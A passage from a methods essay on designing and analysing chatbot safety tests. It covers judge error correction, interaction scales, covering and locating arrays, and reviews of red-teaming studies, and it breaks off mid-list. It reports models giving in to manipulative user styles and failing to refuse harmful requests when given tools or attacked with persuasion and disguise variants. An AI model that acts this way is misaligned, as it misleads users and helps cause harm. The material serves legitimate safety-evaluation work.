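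| Judge | Agreement, Korean | Agreement, Swahili | Judged unsafe, Korean | Judged unsafe, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 64% | 37.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 100% | 70% | 36.1% | 14.7% |

The model appears far less safe in Swahili than in Korean when Gemma judges the responses, but far safer when Qwen3Guard does. The two judges' ratings nearly match for Korean, so which language looks less safe depends on their errors in Swahili.

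The same problem can make two attributes appear to interact. The measured failure rate depends on the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe answers it passes. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the relationship is:

**measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

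Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of plain requests and 50% of requests that use role play, in both English and Swahili. The judge is always right in English but right only 70% of the time in Swahili, whether the answer is safe or harmful. The measured failure rate for plain requests in Swahili is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%.

| Attack style | True rate in both languages | Measured in English | Measured in Swahili |
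|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Role play | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Role play seems to add 40 percentage points in English but only 16 in Swahili. A tester would wrongly report that the effect of role play depends on the language and that plain requests are much more dangerous in Swahili. Testing more prompts would only make the tester more confident in both conclusions.

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can be reversed:

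**true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For plain requests in Swahili, this gives (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 10%, the correct answer. The tester has to estimate the judge's accuracy separately for each language from human-labelled answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when a judge's accuracy differs between two models, applying the same correction to both can make the better model look worse with high statistical confidence. The same could happen with two languages.

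The correction is also imprecise when the judge is poor, because it divides by a small number. If people label 100 safe and 100 harmful Swahili answers, the corrected estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, no matter how many more answers the judge scores. If people instead labelled 200 answers to plain Swahili requests, and the tester estimated the rate directly from those labels, the margin would be about 4 points. So when the judge is this weak in a language, the tester should pay people to judge the answers and skip the correction.

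Better instructions may not correct a judge's errors. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly applied their default definition of "unsafe" even when the prompt gave a different one. Explaining new slang and recent events helped on English prompts, but explaining regional terms didn't consistently help in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. A newer model isn't always a better judge either. Ugarte and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4.

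Judge errors also change how many tests a tester needs. The earlier figure of 59 passes in a row to rule out a 5% failure rate holds only if the judge catches every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a live transaction system that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge flags one failing answer in five, a 5% failure rate appears as 1%, and ruling out the 5% rate takes 299 passes in a row.

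## Telling an interaction from separate effects

Suppose a tester has checked the prompts and the judge, and finds these failure rates for a chatbot:

| | Plain request | Role play |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 7% |
| Swahili | 10% | 20% |

Two separate effects could explain why role play in Swahili fails more often than role play in English or a plain request in Swahili. Swahili adds 8 percentage points to the baseline failure rate of 2%, and role play adds 5, so without an interaction, a tester should expect a failure rate of 2 + 8 + 5 = 15% when a prompt has both. The two attributes interact only if the actual rate differs from 15%.

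### Two predictions for one combination

Let p00 be the failure rate at the baseline, p10 the rate with only the first value, p01 the rate with only the second, and p11 the rate with both. The additive prediction is:

**predicted rate = p10 + p01 − p00**

Subtracting this from the observed rate gives the interaction contrast:

**interaction contrast = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00**

For Swahili and role play, it is 20 − 10 − 7 + 2 = 5 percentage points.

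The other common prediction adds effects on the log-odds. The odds of a failure are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the prediction is:

**predicted odds = odds10 × odds01 ÷ odds00**

The odds of failure are 0.0204 at the baseline, 0.1111 with Swahili and 0.0753 with role play. If the two effects are separate, the predicted odds with both are 0.1111 × 0.0753 ÷ 0.0204 = 0.41, which is a failure rate of 0.41 ÷ 1.41 = 29%.

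The observed 20% is 5 percentage points above the additive prediction and 9 points below the log-odds prediction. A tester could therefore truthfully report that Swahili and role play make each other worse, based on the additive prediction, or that they partly cancel out, based on the log-odds prediction.

When failures are rare, adding log-odds usually predicts a higher combined failure rate than adding the increases in failure rate. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two effects multiply the risk, the result always exceeds the additive prediction. At high failure rates, the order can reverse. If the baseline is 50% and each value alone raises it to 80%, adding the increases gives an impossible 110%, while adding log-odds gives 94%.

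A well-known medical case has the same ambiguity. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. Adding the effects gives an expected figure of 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9, and multiplying them gives about 221. The observed 43.1 was significantly below 221 but not significantly different from 30.9. They conclude that the data alone can't settle whether the two causes act independently or weaken each other.

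VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. A report that "language and attack style interact" is therefore not very informative unless the scale is given.

The exception is a crossover interaction, in which a value raises the failure rate in one setting and lowers it in another. No change of scale can remove it. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, found one when they gave four models the same 363 adversarial prompts in English and Mexican Spanish. With text-only prompts, switching to Spanish lowered the attack success rate of Pixtral Large from 55% to 33% but raised that of Qwen Omni from 31% to 36%. Different people judged the answers in each language, so the size of either change is uncertain. But if the Spanish judges had simply been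 more lenient, both rates would have fallen.

### Which scale to use

The additive scale is the right one for deciding where a fix would prevent the most harm. In the example, eliminating the effect of role play would prevent 5 failures per 100 role-play prompts in English and 10 in Swahili. Going by the odds ratios would reverse the priority, because role play multiplies the odds of a failure by 3.7 in English but only 2.3 in Swahili. In a similar example from VanderWeele and Knol, 100 doses of a drug cure more people in the group with the smaller risk ratio.

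Log-odds are better for predicting combinations when failure rates vary widely, because the predictions stay between 0% and 100%. They are also easier to use with many attributes, because logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, works on log-odds, while linear models of a failure rate often don't converge when they include other variables.

The statistical model therefore determines which kind of interaction a tester measures. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) explains that an interaction term measures a departure from addition in a linear model of the risk, and a departure from multiplication in a logistic model. Researchers often use whichever model is their software's default. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interactions or similar differences between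 groups, but only one study reported an additive measure.

They recommend reporting both scales and, where possible, the rates themselves, so that readers can calculate either. Ford and colleagues did something similar, estimating interactions between language and attack strategy on the log-odds scale and also publishing the raw attack success rates. Their model gives each prompt and each human judge its own baseline, because verdicts on the same prompt are not independent. The chatbot's tester needs the same adjustment if the same 50 base requests appear throughout the array.

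### Testing 738 pairs at once

A tester can compare the four rates for one pair by hand, but testing hundreds of pairs requires a prediction for each one and a way to limit false discoveries due to chance. *LLM GerryMandering*, the November 2026 audit by Rahul and colleagues, is the most careful attempt at this for language models.

Their 10,000 personas have six identity attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Each persona appears in one of 50 short scenes, such as a queue at a public office. A model answers 82 questionnaire items about the person, one at a time. For example, it rates its agreement with "This person is the life of the party." The researchers combined the answers into nine scores, such as extraversion, anxiety and depression. They tested the 738 pairs of identity values that at least 50 personas shared.

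They argue that many audits of combined identities use a "single-attribute criterion", which flags a pair of attribute values if its ratings are further from the average than those for either value alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above average on depression. If the effects simply add, the ratings for a Muslim woman are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average. This is more than 3 or 4, so the criterion flags the pair even though the attributes don't interact.

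The criterion flags a pair of values when their combined effect is larger than either effect alone. Each value's effect is a vector in the space of scores. If two of these vectors have the same length and the angle between them is less than 120 degrees, their sum is longer than either one, so the criterion flags the pair even if the effects add exactly. If the angle is greater than 120 degrees, the sum is shorter than either vector, and a real interaction can go unnoticed.

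Rahul and colleagues instead fit a linear regression with one coefficient for every value of every attribute and no interaction terms. For each pair, they average the differences between the observed and predicted scores over all the personas that have both values. The length of this average difference is the additive residual distance:

**additive residual distance = ‖ average of (observed scores − predicted scores) ‖**

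The double bars mean the length of the arrow. If the effects of the two values simply add, this length is zero apart from noise. Including all six attributes in the regression matters because the personas with a given pair of values might happen to include more poor people than usual, and the regression removes the effect of being poor.

#### Keeping the separate effects in the comparison

To decide whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the researchers need to know what distances occur when nothing interacts. A common method shuffles the identities among the personas, but this also removes the separate effects of each identity. Almost any pair will then look unusual compared with the shuffled data. Their test, a version of the Freedman–Lane method, keeps the separate effects:

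1. For each persona, keep the regression's prediction and randomly flip the sign of the difference between prediction and observation. An interaction pushes everyone with that pair in the same direction, so random flips cancel it out.
2. Refit the regression to the new data and recalculate every distance. Repeat this 2,000 times.
3. Put all the distances on a common scale, because small groups vary more by chance.
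4. In each artificial dataset, record the largest standardised distance among the 738 pairs. Flag a real pair only if its distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The last step controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false flag in the whole search. Without this step, testing each of 738 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce about 37 false flags even if no pair interacted.

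A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. In one comparison in the audit, which used a different test, switching to this option raised the share of planted interactions found from 78% to 89% but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 93% to 64%. That may be acceptable for choosing what to test next, but not for a published list of dangerous combinations.

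#### How well the test works

Nobody knows which pairs truly interact in a real model's answers, so the researchers used those answers to build artificial datasets that kept the separate effects but removed the interactions. Any pair flagged in these datasets was therefore a false positive. Across 150 of these datasets, the single-attribute criterion with the shuffling method flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the new test.

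They then planted interactions of known size. For a fair comparison, they used the repaired test, which keeps the separate effects, with the single-attribute criterion. The criterion then raised almost no false flags, but it found only 32% of the planted interactions, while the new method found 84%.

The 84% somewhat overstates the new method's performance, because the planted pattern copied interactions that the method had already flagged in real answers. But the criterion also has a weakness that doesn't depend on this pattern. When the researchers planted a moderate interaction at a right angle to the pair's separate effects, the criterion found none and the new method found 53%. The new method is weaker when an interaction affects only one questionnaire item, because it averages over many items. In that case, testing each item separately found 97% of the planted interactions, compared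 with 53% for the new method, although about half of the flags from separate testing were wrong.

All the methods made more errors when the researchers rounded the artificial answers to whole numbers, as in a real questionnaire. Suppose a persona's underlying score on an item is 2.2, and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone raises the score to 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The rounded answers show an interaction that the underlying scores don't have.

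On rounded data, the new test flagged at least one false pair in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. That figure leaves out flags on pairs where rounding created a detectable interaction. Including them, as the researchers' pre-registered plan requires, raises the rate to 40%. The published alternatives the researchers tested on rounded data did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets.

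In safety tests, pass/fail verdicts can make separate effects look like an interaction. If role play and a false claim of authority each make an answer slightly more harmful, the answer may cross the judge's threshold only when a prompt has both. The failure is real, but it doesn't show that the combination has any effect beyond the two separate ones. Logistic regression partly allows for this, because it is equivalent to adding the effects and random noise on a hidden score, then applying a threshold.

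#### What it found in real models

Across 13 open models, the new test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs, or 3.0%. The single-attribute criterion flagged 52, even after a significance test, and only about nine pairs were flagged by both. The new test's share rose to 7.5% when it used the 82 separate answers instead of the nine scores, so the share depends on how one measures the responses.

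Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the tested pairs but a third of the flags. Under the main wording, for example, models typically rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest. The difference was only 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21.

When the researchers ran five of the models on new personas, about half of the flagged pairs were significant again, including nearly all the strongest ones. Rewording the prompts changed the results more. Gender identity and orientation still interacted in most models, but the direction of the effect varied with the wording. The negative anxiety effect for queer transgender personas appeared in 7 of 12 models under the original wording, in 5 under one new wording, and in 1 under another. A single flagged pair therefore needs further testing, and a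 claim about its direction needs evidence from more than one wording.

The researchers also tested four combinations directly by changing two labels in a persona and keeping everything else fixed. These comparisons confirmed the main interaction between gender identity and orientation in all 13 open models. They also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of them, which the main test had missed because too few personas shared each combination. The researchers used age and class as a reference because they expected little interaction between them, but the rule used by the testing tool HInter flagged even that pair in every model.

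The study measures which traits models attribute to people, not harm. Rating a persona as unusually extraverted doesn't necessarily harm anyone, and two attributes whose effects only add can still be very harmful together if both effects are large. The 3.0% is therefore not an estimate of how often harmful answers depend on combinations.

The method also works for safety tests if the tester replaces sign flipping with artificial verdicts. Flipping signs assumes that positive and negative differences are equally likely, which isn't true of rare failures. If the model predicts a 5% failure rate, a failure differs from the prediction by 95 points and a pass by 5. The tester can generate each artificial verdict at random using its predicted failure rate, refit the model, and record the largest departure among all the pairs.

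### What a minimal pairwise array cannot estimate

In a minimal array of strength 2, many pairs occur in only one row. One row is enough to expose a failure if the pair fails often, but not to estimate an interaction, even if the tester runs thousands of prompts per row.

In the four-row array from the first section, the format is JSON when a prompt has Swahili or the nurse but not both, and plain prose otherwise. Suppose JSON raises the failure rate from 10% to 20% and nothing else has any effect. The interaction contrast for Swahili and the nurse is then 10 − 20 − 20 + 10 = −20 percentage points. The tester would report a large interaction where there is none, because this contrast compares the two plain-prose rows with the two JSON rows. Running more prompts in the same four rows would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not remove this bias.

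The chatbot's 80-row array has the same problem on a larger scale. A model with a baseline and separate effects has 29 coefficients, which 80 rows are enough to estimate. Adding interactions for every pair of attributes raises the number to 331, and no analysis can recover that many coefficients from 80 different settings.

Detecting a small interaction takes many prompts, even when all four combinations are available. In the example at the start of this section, a tester would need 1,050 prompts per combination to have about an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point departure from addition. That is 4,200 prompts for one pair, more than the chatbot's whole budget of 2,400. Large interactions take far fewer prompts to detect. If three combinations fail 2% of the time and the fourth fails 50% of the time, 20 prompts for each will usually be enough.

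A practical approach is to use the array to find failing rows and estimate the separate effects, then use new prompts to test the combinations that look suspicious.

### Finding the combination behind a failing row

If tests always gave the same result, a tester could narrow down the cause by elimination. In the rule Grömping describes, the tester lists every pair that occurs in a failing row and crosses off those that also occur in a passing row. With the 56-row array from earlier, this leaves one candidate pair for one failing row and three for another.

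Suppose the last row of the chatbot's 80-row array fails and every other row passes. That row combines misinformation, all three tricks, engineer, Arabic and JSON. Eight of its ten pairs also occur in rows that passed, so only two pairs could have caused the failure: misinformation with all three tricks, and Arabic with JSON. None of the row's ten triples occurs in any other row, so any of them could also be responsible.

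To find out, the tester changes one value at a time, using replacements that have passed elsewhere. The original row needs new prompts too, because the tester picked it for having failed, and its first results probably exaggerate its failure rate. With 20 prompts for each version, the results might be:

| Change to the row | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Privacy instead of misinformation | 8 |
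| Plain request instead of the three tricks | 10 |
| No persona instead of the engineer | 9 |
| English instead of Arabic | 1 |
| Plain prose instead of JSON | 0 |

The failures nearly disappear when either Arabic or JSON is replaced, and changing any other attribute makes little difference, so the combination of Arabic and JSON is the cause. To estimate the interaction, the tester also runs 20 prompts with English and plain prose, leaving the row's other attributes unchanged. If none of them fails, the interaction contrast is 45 − 0 − 5 + 0 = 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 64. The investigation takes 140 prompts in total.

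Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that follow-up tests of this kind don't suit systems whose results vary. Repeating the tests largely solves the problem for a combination that fails 45% of the time, but one that fails 5% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of passing all 20 prompts.

Changing one value at a time can also mislead if a row has two separate causes of failure. If both suspected pairs in the example caused failures, the three tricks would still work on the misinformation request after Arabic was removed, and every version of the row would keep failing. The tester should then start from a prompt that passes and add one suspected pair at a time.

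#### Classification trees

A tester can fit a classification tree to existing test results to look for combinations that may cause failures. The program finds the attribute value, such as Arabic, that best separates failing prompts from passing ones and splits the data on it. It then repeats the search within each group. If the branch for prompts with both Arabic and JSON has a high failure rate, that pair is a candidate for testing.

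A branch is not evidence of an interaction, because a tree will also split on two values whose effects add. A tree can also miss interactions. If prompts fail when they have exactly one of two values, neither value looks important on its own, so the program may never split on them. A tree also can't separate combinations that always occur together, such as the two suspects in the example above.

#### Locating and detecting arrays

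A tester can choose rows in advance so that the pattern of failures identifies the cause without follow-up tests. Charles Colbourn and Daniel McClary introduced locating arrays for this purpose in 2008. In the simplest kind, no two pairs occur in exactly the same set of rows. If one pair causes all the failures, it is the only pair that occurs in exactly the failing rows.

For three attributes with two values each, a covering array needs four rows and a locating array needs six: 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110. As before, the digits stand for language, persona and format, with 1 for Swahili, the nurse and JSON. Suppose row 110 fails (Swahili, nurse, plain prose). In the four-row covering array, all three of its pairs would be suspects. In the six-row array, each produces a different pattern:

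| Cause | Failing rows |
|---|---|
| Swahili with a nurse | 110 |
| Swahili with plain prose | 100 and 110 |
| A nurse with plain prose | 010 and 110 |

One chance pass can lead to the wrong diagnosis. If a nurse with plain prose is the cause but row 010 happens to pass, the results point to Swahili with a nurse instead. Dougherty and colleagues therefore build arrays in which the sets of rows containing any two candidate causes differ by at least a chosen number of rows, so that one wrong result is less likely to mislead.

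Allowing for several causes at once makes these arrays much harder to build. With 20 attributes of three values each, there are 1,710 pairs but about 1.46 million possible sets of one or two pairs. Comparing each of those sets with every other takes more than a trillion checks. Earlier programs handled only one cause, and Dougherty and colleagues report the first non-trivial arrays that can locate two. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) adapts the idea to tables with constraints.

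A detecting array gives the stronger guarantee that a single responsible pair can be identified. Every other pair must occur in at least one row that doesn't contain the responsible pair, so that Grömping's elimination rule leaves only that pair. The six-row array doesn't meet this condition, because Swahili with a nurse occurs only in row 110, which also contains a nurse with plain prose. With three two-valued attributes, only the full grid of eight rows meets it.

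Any array of strength 3 is a detecting array for one failing pair. Whichever other pair we compare it with, the failing pair has at least one value that the other pair lacks. Because the array contains every triple, some row combines the other pair with a different value of that attribute. That row passes, which rules out the other pair as the cause of the failure. The chatbot's 480-row array therefore identifies a single failing pair without follow-up tests, as long as results don't vary.

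Outcomes do vary, so strict elimination, which rules out any pair found in a row that passes every prompt, would often rule out the pair that causes the failures. Arabic with JSON occurs in 23 of the 480 rows. If it fails 45% of the time and each row has five prompts, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of those rows passes every prompt. The tester should instead compare failure rates, because about 45% of the 115 prompts with Arabic and JSON would fail, far more than for any other pair.

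## Whether failures cluster in combinations of attributes

Covering arrays are most useful when failures occur only with particular combinations of a few attribute values. Bug reports suggest that such failures are common in conventional software. The evidence for language models is newer, and attributes acting separately, or chance, could also explain much of it.

### How many conditions trigger a software fault

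Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, reviewed bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server and counted the conditions needed to trigger each bug. For example, one bug left a subscription window blank until the user entered a search term. They counted one condition for this bug, because opening the window was enough to trigger it.

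| Conditions needed | Browser (194 bugs) | Server (171 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 or fewer | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| 3 or fewer | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| 4 or fewer | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 5 or fewer | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% |

Most of these bugs, 71% in the browser and 58% in the server, needed a combination of at least two conditions. But the combinations were usually small enough that an array of strength 3 would have included the trigger for about nine bugs in ten, provided the tester had listed the right attributes and values.

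In other systems, the maximum number of conditions needed to trigger a fault is similar, but the share of faults needing each number differs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system to a comparison of several earlier studies. In a study of recalled medical devices, 97% of the faults needed at most two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In a study of operating system functions, trying every value of each input once triggered more than 80% of the detected errors. None of the faults whose triggers the researchers could count needed more than six conditions.

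These figures cover only reported faults. Kuhn and Reilly warn that the reports do not describe how much testing took place, so easier bugs may be overrepresented. In the 2004 comparison, faults in released products had simpler triggers than those in systems under development, the opposite of what would be expected if testing removes the easy faults first. However, the comparison covered only a few systems. Kuhn calls the combined data "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

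The counts are also uncertain. Many server reports listed a set of configuration settings, and some of these may have been irrelevant, which would make the count too high. Some browser reports named a single function that may have set several conditions, which would make the count too low. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls gave enough information to count the conditions.

Pairwise testing can also miss many bugs in some parts of a system even when its average detection rate is high. NASA's Remote Agent software planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of input values found 88% of the bugs in how the software searched for a workable plan, but only half of those in its engine and interfaces.

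A tester can't always tell from the results when to stop increasing the strength. In an example from the 2019 slides by Kuhn and colleagues, 36,626 tests covered every combination of chosen values in a standard for browser events. Smaller test sets gave these results:

| Strength | Tests | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 702 | 27 |
| 3 | 1,342 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,818 | 72 |
| 5 | 2,742 | 72 |

Testing triples found no failures that testing pairs had missed, so a tester might reasonably have stopped there and missed 45 failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now states that testing all pairs is not enough. It recommends strengths of 4 to 6 for strong assurance, though even these do not guarantee finding every defect.

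### Why the result may not transfer

Programs fail on combinations of input values because they branch on conditions. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a device that fails when its altitude setting is 0 and its flow volume is below 2.2 litres per minute. In the code, one `if` statement checks the altitude and another nested inside it checks the volume, so the faulty line runs only when both conditions hold.

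A language model's tendency to fail can instead shift a little with every attribute. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of default prompts, and each of five attributes has one risky value that triples the odds of failure:

| Risky values in the prompt | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

The prompt with all five risky values fails most of the time, even though the values do not interact on the log-odds scale. Each added risky value raises the failure rate, so it makes little sense to ask how many conditions this failure needs.

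The two kinds of failure look different in follow-up tests. In the earlier example of Arabic and JSON, replacing either value nearly eliminated the failures, and replacing any other value made little difference. Here, replacing any one of the five values lowers the rate from 71% to 45%, so a tester looking for a responsible pair will not find one. However, the array does not have to contain the worst combination, because a tester can predict it by estimating the five separate effects from other rows.

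Real models could behave either way, or both. Training a model to refuse certain requests might produce something close to a branch, so answering the question requires experiments.

### Identity words that change a label only together

Some of the strongest evidence that failures depend on combinations of attributes appears to come from *HINTER* (also written HInter), a testing tool by Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025). The tool replaces words about race, gender or body in an existing text and checks whether a model's classification changes. It discards any new text whose grammatical structure no longer matches the original. A change of label after two swaps counts as an intersectional error, and the error is "hidden" if neither swap alone changes the label.

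GPT-3.5 judged one film review negative, and still did when "British" became "Pakistani" or when "people" became "trans women". When both words changed, it judged the review positive.

Souani and colleagues tested 18 older models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 16 smaller classifiers trained on legal texts. Across five datasets, making two swaps changed the label for 14.61% of the texts. Of those errors, 16.62% were hidden, meaning that testing single swaps would have missed them. These hidden errors occurred in about 2.4% of the generated texts.

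If a label changes only after both identities are swapped, that is a good reason to test pairs of swaps, but it doesn't show that the two identities interact. Two effects that simply add can together cross a threshold that neither crosses alone, as with the rounded answers in the identity audit by Rahul and colleagues.

Random variation can also create hidden errors. Suppose the swaps have no effect, but a model with two possible labels gives its less common answer in 5% of runs. The text with two swaps will then get a different label from the original 9.5% of the time, and 45% of these errors will be hidden. Souani and colleagues tried to limit this by turning off random sampling in the general-purpose models. The small classifiers do not sample their answers, yet one of them, Legal-BERT, had the highest share of hidden errors, at 38%. For these classifiers, a threshold is a more plausible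 alternative to a true interaction than noise is.

The results also depend heavily on the task. When choosing labels for European Union laws from a list of 100, GPT-3.5 changed its answer for 91% of the texts with two swaps, but only 0.5% of those errors were hidden, because a single swap had nearly always changed the answer too. For film reviews, which have only two labels, GPT-3.5 changed its answer for 7% of the texts, and 28% of those errors were hidden. The chance of a hidden error therefore depends partly on how easily the label changes in general.

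Some swaps also change the meaning of the text. One published example replaces "cute" with "manly" in a review sentence about a film, not a person. A model could judge the two versions differently without being biased.

### Manipulative styles under two system prompts

A full factorial design can separate main effects from interactions more cleanly. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* combined two system prompts with four manipulative styles, each present or absent, for 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of every question. One system prompt prioritized truth and the other pleasing the user. The styles were demanding obedience, insulting the model, making approval conditional on the answer, and insisting that the model accept the user's version of reality.

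The researchers tested six models from 2025 on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. They measured whether the models answered correctly and whether they gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer.

The system prompt had a large main effect. Telling a model to please the user lowered its odds of a correct answer in all six models and raised its odds of giving in, although the increase was not statistically significant for Qwen3-Max. Among the styles, insisting on the user's reality had the clearest effect across models.

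To check for interactions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with each feature coded as −1 or +1. If b is a style's main effect and c is its interaction with the system prompt, adding the style multiplies the odds of giving in by:

**exp(2(b − c)) when truth comes first, and exp(2(b + c)) when pleasing the user comes first**

For insisting on the user's reality, the published coefficients give:

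| Model | Truth first | Pleasing the user first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 3.6 | × 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | × 5.1 | × 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | × 184 | × 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | × 3.3 | × 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | × 2.6 | × 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | × 6.5 | × 3.7 |

In Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the style makes the model more likely to give in under one system prompt and less likely under the other. Because the effect reverses direction, the interaction can't be an artifact of the log-odds scale. It is statistically significant in both models, although the published tests do not test the decrease separately. In the other four models, the style raises the odds of giving in under both prompts, and its effect does not differ significantly between them.

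Across all four styles, 7 of the 24 interactions for giving in were significant. None were in the three smaller Qwen3 models, though these models did show interactions for correct answers. In Qwen3-32B, insisting on the user's reality cut the odds of a correct answer by 43% when truth came first and by 77% when pleasing the user came first. Two attributes can therefore interact for one outcome even when their effects simply add up for another.

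The regression includes interactions between the system prompt and each style, but not between styles, so it can't show whether, for example, insults and demands for obedience reinforce each other. The full grid does contain the data needed to test this. The questions were also harmless, so the results may not apply to refusals.

### Tool use and prompt structure

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests from three benchmarks to 11 models that accept both images and text. They tested the models with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in on the image. In all 33 comparisons, the models failed to refuse a larger share of requests when they had tools.

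A prompt that tells a model how to use tools also has a different structure, which might have caused the increase. To check, the researchers ran a two-by-two test on five proprietary models:

| Prompt | No tools | Tools | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 22.0% | 25.8% | +3.8 points |
| Structured | 22.1% | 26.3% | +4.2 points |

The interaction contrast is 26.3 − 25.8 − 22.1 + 22.0 = 0.4 percentage points. The margins of error on the two tool effects are 0.4 and 0.5 points, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The conclusion is the same on the log-odds scale, because tools multiply the odds of failure by about 1.23 with the minimal prompt and 1.26 with the structured one.

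This is good evidence that tool use and prompt structure have separate effects on average. It's also an easy case, since prompt structure changed the failure rate by no more than half a point. Averaging over models and benchmarks could also hide interactions. In the main experiment, tools raised Qwen3-VL's failure rate by 16.0 points on one benchmark, VLSBench, but by only 5.4 and 3.7 on the other two. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose least on VLSBench, by 0.8 points. The effect of tools may therefore depend on the kind of request, in a way that differs between models.

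The effect of tool use may also grow with the number of calls. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, the failure rate rose from one tool call to two, and again at three or more. The models chose how many calls to make, so harder requests may explain part of this pattern. But repeating the original request and image in the prompt just before the final answer lowered the failure rate, which suggests that the models were partly losing track of the request.

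### Attack variants that succeed on different requests

An attack style can also interact with the request itself. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried variants of two automated attacks on 100 harmful requests. In one attack, a second model rewrites the request over several rounds, using one of three persuasion strategies. The table gives the attack success rate of each strategy and the share of requests on which at least one succeeded. The last column shows what that share would be if the strategies succeeded independently of one another:

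| Target model | Rounds | Each strategy | At least one | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 24%, 19%, 17% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 69%, 55%, 53% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 35%, 31%, 28% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75%, 64%, 61% | 93% | 96% |

The strategies' successes were close to independent. If the same requests had been vulnerable to every strategy, the best strategy would have found nearly all of them. The second attack, which disguises the text of the request, has 36 variants. Against Mistral-7B, its best variant succeeded on 81% of the requests, but every request was vulnerable to at least one variant.

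An attacker can try several variants, so the success rate of any one variant understates the total exposure. But a higher combined success rate doesn't prove that different strategies suit different requests, because repeating the same strategy might also succeed on new requests by chance. If the best strategy had a 69% chance on every request, three attempts would succeed at least once on 97% of them. The comparison doesn't include a fair baseline, such as running the best strategy three times on each request.

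There is better evidence of an interaction between two settings of the second attack, the amount of disguise and the number of examples in the prompt. These are the success rates against Mistral-7B, a model from 2023:

| | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 81% | 80% |
| Full disguise | 17% | 0% |

Adding a second example barely changes the success rate without the disguise but reduces it to zero with the disguise. At two intermediate levels of disguise, the second example also reduces the success rate to zero, from 28% and 24%. Full disguise never succeeded on the other two target models, so this interaction may be specific to Mistral-7B.

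The possible interaction between request and attack style is a reason to treat the base request as another attribute in a covering array. The chatbot's 50 base requests and eight attack styles make 400 pairs. The earlier plan of 480 rows with five requests per row already includes each pair six times, once with every persona. A plan of 80 rows with one request per row would include at most 80 of the pairs.

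### Predicting errors on combined concepts

If failures cluster in certain combinations, a tester would want to know which ones before running any tests. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these combinations from the model's internal activity. They propose that a model represents concepts as directions in that activity, and that concepts with similar directions interfere when a prompt needs both.

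One of their tasks uses two-step questions, such as asking for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model each step separately, and record its internal activity as a vector.
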